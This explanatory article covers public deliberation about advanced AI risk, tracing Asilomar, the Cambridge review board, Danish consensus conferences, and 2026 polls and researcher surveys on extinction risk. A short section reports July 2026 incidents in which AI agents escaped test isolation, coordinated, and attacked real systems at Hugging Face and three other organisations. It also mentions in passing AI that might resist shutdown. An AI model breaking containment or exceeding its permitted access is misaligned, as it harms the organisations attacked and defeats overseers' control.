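# Public deliberation about advanced AI: how scientists and citizens discuss the risks, and what public forums achieve

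## Public deliberation and the dispute about advanced AI: background

Public deliberation is discussion in which people learn about an issue and weigh opposing reasons before they judge. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have used it for technologies whose dangers nobody could yet measure, starting with genetic engineering. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject, and a difficult one, because the specialists who would brief the public disagree about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and whether the result could be a catastrophe.

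### The dispute among specialists

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work, together with the systems now approaching that level. People who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. A program may solve competition mathematics problems better than almost any human but lose track of a project that an office worker would finish in a month. People will judge that program differently depending on whether they go by examination results or finished work.

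An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and it depends heavily on the level chosen. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked one group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines could fully automate every occupation. The pooled forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

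Forecasters also differ in method. Some extend the measured trends of recent years; others expect those trends to bend when chips, electricity or useful data run short. Past errors do not settle the matter, because they run both ways. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. On the other side, AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected it, as Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. (Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and co-author of a book which argues that advanced AI would kill everyone.)

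Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a close variant of this, namely how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave much larger estimates than the rest.

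Estimates vary this widely partly because each combines judgements about whether such systems will exist, whether they would act against their makers' intentions, and whether people would notice and stop them in time. Small differences at each step produce a large difference in the final estimate. Estimates also depend on assumptions about human behaviour. When Kestin and Soares reused the question in 2026, they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may push answers up. Specialists are also not a neutral sample. Kestin and Soares suggest that understanding the technical difficulties could raise a researcher's estimate, while people who have chosen a career in AI may lean towards a low one.

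Most of this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge rather than from chance. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody has a record of past advanced AIs from which to work out how often they ended badly.

### What counts as deliberation

Several other activities are also called public discussion. An opinion poll records what people think when they are asked, even if they had never considered the matter before. In a consultation, an authority invites comments on a plan and hears only from people who care enough to write, a distortion called self-selection. Lobbyists press an interested party's case on decision-makers, and public relations staff try to improve how others see their employer. People may learn something from any of these, but none of them requires anyone to hear the other side before making up their mind.

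Even focus groups, which bring ordinary people together, fall short of public deliberation because their sponsors want reactions to issues they have chosen themselves. In the better deliberative formats, citizens control the agenda, as Patrick Hamlett explains in *Consensus Conferences*.

Public deliberation usually takes place in a mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble the population. Organisers commonly select members by lottery, known as sortition, with quotas for traits such as age and education. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion. Ideally, a control group of comparable people answers the same questions without taking part.

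### Three complaints in one phrase

People who say there is "not enough discussion" of AI can mean that people know too little to judge, that experts do not speak openly about what they believe and doubt, or that the public has no say in what happens. These problems need largely different remedies. Better teaching does not help a researcher who fears for her job if she talks, and the public can still have no say even when researchers speak openly.

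People who complain that the public knows too little often assume the deficit model, the view that public disagreement with experts comes from ignorance and that information will cure it. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, rejects this view outright. It cites studies of technical controversies in which opponents understood the science well enough but disagreed with the experts about how to live with the technology. The argument is persuasive where values are at stake but too sweeping as a general rule, because some public fears rest on factual claims that later evidence can confirm or refute. The early history of genetic engineering contains a good example.

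### Asilomar and Cambridge

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that a harmless microbe might acquire resistance to antibiotics or a gene that causes cancer. Paul Berg, who helped write the request, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that researchers universally observed the moratorium, though many disliked it. He was also a chief organiser of the meeting that followed in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where some 140 to 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, decided that the work should resume under strict safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into official guidelines in 1976.

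The biologists did well on openness. They raised the alarm about their own work, and by Berg's account more than a tenth of those present were journalists, who afterwards reported the quarrels as well as the agreement. But the public had no part in the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private" (quoted in *CRISPR Democracy*). The organisers also kept ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that this was deliberate, partly because time was short and partly because the applications in question seemed remote.

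A year later the dispute reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the three tests produced a different mix of results. Harvard University wanted a laboratory for the riskier class of experiments. Scheffler (2025) describes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* how the university advertised the required public meeting in the classified pages of a local paper, in a notice that mentioned a plan to "renovate" space but not recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a Boston weekly picked up the story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

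Now residents had a say, and experts argued in front of them, with Nobel laureates on both sides. What the hearings lacked was knowledge. According to the local newspaper Cambridge Day, in an anniversary account of 2026, questioners wanted to hear whether the risk was zero, scientists replied in probabilities, and the mayor warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. (Science for the People was a group of left-wing scientists that had campaigned on the issue.)

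The council also asked for a review board. In a letter kept in the City of Cambridge (1976) files, the city manager rejected the idea of seating supporters and opponents side by side, and chose residents instead. The seven members, who included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company, met twice a week for four months and heard both camps as a jury would. None had done biological research. They recommended that the experiments go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the national ones, and the council made those rules law in 1977. The board was not strictly a mini-public, since its members were not chosen by lottery. But the town that had talked about Frankenstein in June had a considered and unanimous judgement by the winter, mostly because seven residents had been given time and help to learn.

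The fears proved unfounded. Berg wrote in 2004 that hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. To that extent, the deficit model was right that information mattered. But no experiment could refute the board members' other argument, that decisions about risks and benefits should not rest with "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

People still dispute whether Asilomar earned the public's trust. Berg thinks it did, because the scientists spoke up before anyone accused them. Benjamin Hurlbut, in a *Science* essay of January 2025 that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part, argues that self-regulation kept things quiet in the short run but led to distrust later. The pickets outside Cambridge city hall in 1976 count against Berg's view, as does one resident's recollection in *Cambridge Day* that people took the scientists'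 voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

### From Denmark to the extinction statement

Denmark turned Cambridge's improvised approach into a routine. American health officials had already used "consensus development conferences" to settle medical questions with a social side, according to teaching material from The Open University. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, redesigned the format around lay people and applied it to gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly stress that the technology was still at an early stage.

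The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* preserves the Board's own description of the process. Staff wrote to about 1,000 randomly selected adults and picked 14 from those who wanted to take part, so some self-selection remained, though they mixed ages, occupations and regions. Over two weekends the panel read, drew up its questions and helped to choose the experts. Over the three days of the public conference, the experts answered, and the panel questioned them further and then withdrew to write its conclusions. On the last day the experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions. Members of parliament received the conclusions, and the Board credited the conferences with prompting some new regulation. Participedia records that the Board held more than 20 conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011. By then the idea had spread to other countries.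 Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, dates the official turn to "dialogue" between experts and public in Britain and the European Union to around 2000.

AI researchers came to the subject later and began by talking to each other. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, with a list of research priorities attached. Thousands signed, including many leading AI scientists. The letter gave the public no particular role. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 67-page study by Katja Grace of whether the familiar story of Asilomar was true and what it might teach about AI. Berg himself had doubted that the Asilomar model would work elsewhere. He thought it had worked because the scientists acted before a fixed opposition had formed, and he expected it to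 fail where economic self-interest was strong. AI looks much more like the case he warned about, because some of the world's largest companies are competing to build it.

In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, said in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated purposes were to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge that many experts shared that concern. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies,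 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that no Meta executives had signed.

In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion has some logic, since a company that calls its product dangerous also calls it powerful, but it does not explain why university professors signed, many of whom had nothing to sell. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement was a considerable step towards candour among experts, but a single sentence without a probability, a date or a reason could teach the public very little.

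The 2023 statement also bound nobody. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) distinguishes a promise, by which speakers commit themselves, from a petition, by which they ask others to act. The biologists in 1975 made a promise, which a regulator could turn into rules. The 2023 signatories made something closer to a petition, although several ran the companies whose work they were warning about.

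### Why the question sharpened in 2026

Incidents in July 2026 gave the warnings concrete examples. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

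On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that no general slowdown was necessary.

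Engineers can explain a good deal about how the agents got out. But how fast to develop AI depends on how much danger people will accept for which benefits, and running an AI company confers no special authority to decide that. There was no obvious institution to make the decision either. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, written in June before the breaches, Rose (2026) reported that nearly eight in ten Americans thought government regulation of AI was urgent, but that there was little agreement on whom they would trust to do it. Kris Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, complained that the industry was building the future without involving the people it was building it for.

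## What the public knows and expects about advanced AI

Polls published in the autumn of 2026 leave little doubt that Americans are uneasy about AI, but the evidence that they don't understand it is much weaker. People who complain about poor public understanding tend to conflate how worried people are, how much they have heard, what they know, and when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Pollsters measure worry often and fairly well. They also measure awareness, but only by asking people how much they have heard. Few researchers test factual knowledge, and those who do mostly ask about the chatbots people already use. Fewer still have asked the general public when it expects advanced AI to arrive.

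### How worried people are

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that used probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random instead of letting them sign up. He left out polls of volunteers, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

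In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, and 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited adults had risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Wording may explain a little of that change, because the 2021 question opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

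A majority also thinks that AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Of the respondents, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%).

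CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it. The share who seem to favour a halt depends on what other options a poll offers. In a mid-September Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen slowing down if the poll had offered it.

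### Why one poll found 73% and another 33%

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about human survival. Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Two weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a survey, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Earlier in the year, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, had asked registered voters whether extinction was likely.

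| Poll | Date and sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, as given by The Blaze | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| | | AI poses a significant risk of doing so | 20% |
| | | AI poses a moderate risk of doing so | 26% |
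| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September, 1,202 respondents | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| | | Somewhat concerned | 35% |
| ABC News, with the Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

(The Quinnipiac sample size comes from a Turkish newspaper report, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.)

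Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Parents can be very concerned about a disease they know is rare. Similarly, someone who shares the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned and ABC that the risk was not high.

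The questions described different events, too, since a system that "could potentially threaten" survival might never cause extinction. ABC's respondents also rated extinction alongside more familiar risks, which may have made it look remote. Of these respondents, 73% thought a high risk of AI hacking secure computers was plausible, and 65% thought the same of a high risk of many job losses.

Most of the gap comes from how the polls group their answers. Quinnipiac's 73% combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, while ABC's 33% counts only people who chose the top level of risk. If we compare only the strongest answers, Quinnipiac's figure falls to 38% and the gap shrinks from 40 points to five. The two answers are still not equivalent, since Quinnipiac asked about a feeling of concern and ABC asked for an estimate of risk.

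Politico's poll shows the same effect within a single sample. An editor could accurately report that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate one.

Differences in wording also make it hard to track concern over time. In an earlier poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's later figure was 73%, but YouGov asked about a definite catastrophe and Quinnipiac about a potential threat, so it is unclear how much of the 27-point difference is real change. Concern has probably grown, given Pew's trend and the incidents of July 2026.

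The gap between the parties varies for similar reasons. In Politico's poll, 17% on each side chose "almost certainly". In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews conducted on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

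Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans "believe there is a risk" to human survival. That is a fair guess about many of them, but Quinnipiac did not ask what they believed, and ABC did not ask why people thought the risk was high. Someone who had read a technical report on the July attack could give the same answer as someone who had seen a film about killer robots.

When Quinnipiac next asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This suggests that many of the worried have something other than AI escaping human control in mind. The warnings that specialists signed in 2023 covered more than one danger, so neither group is wrong. But a politician would be reading too much into the 73% by treating it as public support for the theory that AI systems will escape human control.

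People who worry about AI do not always treat it as a priority, either. Jain found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, yet only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain's title attributes this to not caring. Some voters who thought extinction likely may instead have believed that politicians could do nothing about it, or had more immediate concerns, such as paying rent. Many may also never have considered the question until someone asked them.

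### Answers made up on the spot

Political scientists use the term "non-attitudes" for the answers people give pollsters on subjects they have never considered. Philip Converse described them in the 1960s, after finding that many Americans interviewed several times over a few years changed sides on public issues almost at random. A poll produces clear percentages even when many of the answers are non-attitudes, which is why advocates of deliberation distrust polls on unfamiliar subjects.

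Surveys can measure uncertainty about AI by letting people say that they do not know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey of American adults, with 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, nearly all of them the same people. In the survey, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, 30% were not sure about AI's effect on competition with China, and 26% were not sure about its effect on household utility bills. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, about 40% were unsure on each of these questions.

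Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, while a third had no view on which level of government should regulate it. People probably find it easy to say "too little" about something that worries them, even without a settled view, and harder to choose between two levels of government when they know little about what either has done. The answer options also affect how many people say they are unsure. Nobody was unsure about new data centres in their area, but a quarter chose "neither" support nor oppose, which can be a polite way of saying "don't know".

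Only 2% of respondents gave no opinion on the survival question in Quinnipiac's poll, though the other 98% may not have thought it through. But people can report a feeling without knowing much, so non-attitudes are a less serious problem for "how concerned are you?" than for "how high is the risk?".

Researchers can also ask the same people twice, as Converse did. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds of answers about AI's expected impact on the United States over ten years, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. That is almost the same as the 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Random answers would have produced a correlation close to zero, so most people evidently have a real, if loose, general attitude to AI. The figure slightly overstates the public's consistency, since it leaves out about 150 of the 1,241 people in both rounds, presumably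 those who had been unsure at least once. A general outlook is also easier to keep steady than an estimate of the chance of extinction, which Annenberg did not ask for.

Some attitudes toward AI are real but come from politics. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* presents the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure hardly moved from 46%. Both groups had been living with the same technology, so it seems likelier that they were reacting to who was in power and what their own side said about AI than that they had learned opposite lessons about how it works.

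### What people have heard, and what they know

Almost everyone has heard of AI. In Annenberg's summer round, 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it (89% among people under 30), and only 5% said they had heard nothing at all. These figures are self-reported, and "a moderate amount" means different things to a software engineer and to someone who saw a few television items. Annenberg also asked about AI in general, and someone who has heard a lot about students using chatbots for homework may have heard nothing about advanced AI.

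*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested what 2,519 American adults knew about AI in October 2025. It used several factual questions, focusing on "hallucination", the tendency of chatbots to produce false statements that sound true. Of the respondents, 46.6% had heard people say that AI can hallucinate or make things up, and 39.7% said they knew what the word meant in this context. But 74.4% agreed that a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong, and 67.6% rejected the idea that AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Many people evidently knew that AI can make things up without knowing the term for it, so a vocabulary test would have underestimated their knowledge.

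They knew less about what causes the errors. Only 51% rejected the statement that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and only 49% rejected the statement that AI makes things up only when someone uses it badly. Few people agreed with these statements (18% and 15%), and the rest (31% and 36%) neither agreed nor disagreed. Since these are questions of fact, a neutral answer usually means that the person does not know.

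The Rutgers researchers ran a longer quiz between 5 July and 1 August 2026, asking 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. On average, people got 48% right, although 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

The average score of 48% is hard to interpret. If people had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", guessing would have given them about 50%. If they could also say that they were unsure, the same average could come from people who knew about half the answers and admitted not knowing the rest. The average also depends on how hard the statements were. The sample was not random, though the researchers used quotas and weighting to make it resemble the population. Comparing groups is more informative. Daily users scored one point higher than the average but were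 23 points more likely to think that they understood the basics.

Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, said that AI use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The survey results fit her interpretation, but a single survey cannot rule out the reverse, that people who already feel confident about technology are more likely to take up AI. In either case, asking people how much they know partly measures their confidence.

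Someone could know that chatbots invent quotations, and even get a perfect score on these quizzes, without knowing what an AI agent is or why some researchers think a very capable system might resist being switched off. Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe, so a quiz question about it can't have a correct answer. But a researcher could test whether people know that the experts disagree, what the main arguments on each side are, or what the agents did in July 2026. The answers would be much more useful to someone planning a public forum than another score on hallucinations.

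Survey evidence is mixed on the deficit model's prediction that people worry less about AI as they become more familiar with it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But in a Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50% of all adults. These comparisons cannot show how information would affect people's views, because using AI is not the same as understanding it, and people who dislike it may avoid it. To measure that effect, researchers have to inform people and then survey them again.

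### When people expect advanced AI

People who say that AI is developing too fast are not necessarily predicting when it will reach a particular level of ability. Someone may think that AI will never match human experts and still want it to slow down because of its effect on schools. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, included a question slightly closer to timelines. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but their answers don't show what they expected next.

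Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedish adults when they expected AI to lead to six developments. They invited a random sample of 4,046 to answer online or on paper, and 1,026 did so between June and October 2024. For each development, people first said whether AI would lead to it "in the future". If they said yes, they then chose a period, from less than one year to more than 20. The table adds up their answers. "Never" means that the person said AI would not lead to the development.

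| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

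On this evidence, most Swedes in 2024 did not expect human-level AI to come at all. Fors Connolly and colleagues warn that the wording of their question may have encouraged this answer. It asked about "all types of jobs", which resembles the question about occupations for which AI researchers gave such late dates in 2023. Someone who could not imagine a robot working as a hairdresser had good reason to answer "will not", whatever they thought about AI in offices and laboratories.

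Respondents also had no "don't know" option. Between 77 and 89 of them are missing from each row of the table because they skipped the question or gave no date. Others who were unsure probably chose "will not", which sounds cautious but is a prediction that the development will never happen. Another sign that some respondents were guessing is that more of them expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job (28.4%), so at least one in twenty must have expected the first without the second. Those two beliefs are compatible, since a machine might outwit everyone and still be unable to do some manual jobs, but most specialists picture a different sequence.

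The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. They left out the question about jobs because it was neither clearly good news nor clearly bad, and found three groups. Nearly all of the optimists, who made up 47% of the sample, expected medical breakthroughs, and they seldom expected harm. The ambivalent, 42%, mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but around two thirds of them also expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% were sceptics, who expected little of anything. A third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected better living standards.

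People who rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but self-rated knowledge did not reliably distinguish optimists from the ambivalent. People who feel well informed are thus more likely to think that AI will matter, but they disagree on whether it will do serious harm. Higher education, by contrast, raised the odds of being an optimist rather than either a sceptic or ambivalent.

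Self-rated knowledge had even less to do with timing. It was linked to the expected date of only one of the six developments, uncontrollable superintelligence, which people who claimed more knowledge expected later. The correlation was weak, at 0.14, and covers only the third or so of respondents who expected such machines at all. Fors Connolly and colleagues describe this as expertise going with more conservative timelines, but "expertise" is too strong a word for a self-rating on a four-point scale, given how poorly confidence tracked quiz scores at Rutgers.

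The survey's response rate was also only 25%, so people interested in AI may be over-represented. The forecasts are two years old, and the Swedes who gave them had not yet heard of AI agents breaking into a company's computers. If the following two years surprised them as much as they surprised the Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll, many would now give earlier dates.

### Beyond the United States and Europe

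The evidence is patchier for the rest of the world. Fors Connolly and colleagues' review of earlier work cites a 2022 study by Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba of how Australians understand AI, and a 2024 paper by Seth which found that large proportions of people in many countries expected AI to transform society. It also cites several studies that found little knowledge of AI among students, teachers and health professionals. One study of physicians found no relationship between how much they said they knew about AI and what they thought of its use in medicine, which is further evidence against the idea that people who know more about AI view it more favourably. But doctors and teachers are better educated than most people in their countries, so such studies don't show what the general public in India or Nigeria, for example, knows about advanced AI or when it expects it.

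## How openly AI researchers discuss the risks, with each other and in public

By most measures, AI researchers do not discuss existential risk enough, although many worry about it. In a December 2024 survey, about half of them put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. A smaller survey suggests that most have barely encountered some of the main ideas behind the worry. Staff at the leading AI companies know the newest systems best, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet. More of them have spoken out since September 2026, but they often state a probability and not much else, which leaves listeners with little to discuss.

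Discussion is more likely to be open when researchers know the arguments, spend time on them and can say what they think without risking their jobs. Signatures and headlines are poor evidence of discussion, because anyone can sign a statement without having weighed the other side. Whether researchers change their minds is also hard to interpret, since two people who keep their views may not have listened to each other, or may have understood each other fully and still disagree.

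### What researchers say when someone asks them

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay at 5% even if the most worried of the five said 99%. Reporting that "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" is therefore misleading, because it implies that they share a view.

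Many AI researchers, whether optimistic or pessimistic overall, see some chance that AI will turn out very differently from what they expect. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

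The answers also depended on the wording. When Grace's team named human inability to control AI as the cause of the disaster, the median rose to 10%. Logically it should have been no higher than before, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. In another question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a mean of only 9% for the worst outcome, even though respondents had to assume that the machines would exist. Having to divide up the 100% probably lowered the figure.

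In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers critics of the survey by pointing out that the median answer to each of the four questions was 5% or more. This is good support for the claim that the typical respondent does not dismiss the risk, but not for any particular estimate of it.

The respondents may also differ from the researchers who ignored the invitation. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about the traits they could look up, but they could not check what nonrespondents thought about extinction.

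AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

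| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can automate every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, since the mean rose by only two percentage points. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, across three versions of the question. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the version. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% rises by only a few points and passes half.

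AI Impacts also drew a fresh sample, so the difference between the rounds doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds. Few surveys follow the same people over time, and those that do can give a different impression. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, compared the answers of 49 researchers who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their pooled date for human-level AI seemed to move later, from 2062 to 2076, but most of the statistical tests found no significant change.

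A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so the political commentator Richard Hanania overstates the disagreement when he concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything". Respondents split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

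More of the surveyed researchers worried about false information than about existential risk. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% said AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any worry, and only 3% gave existential risk as their main one. Researchers who would mark existential risk as a "substantial concern" on a list may never raise it unprompted, so such ratings may not show how much they talk about it.

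Even a careful survey's findings can lose their qualifications when people repeat them. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described researchers' median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers had answered a broader question that also covered people surviving but permanently losing power.

The results were also 21 months old when published, and they probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the places where AI Impacts looks for respondents. Two newer polls are much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major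 risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts to estimate the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. Readers can easily overlook this last answer when a survey reports only medians and means.

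### Whether they know the arguments

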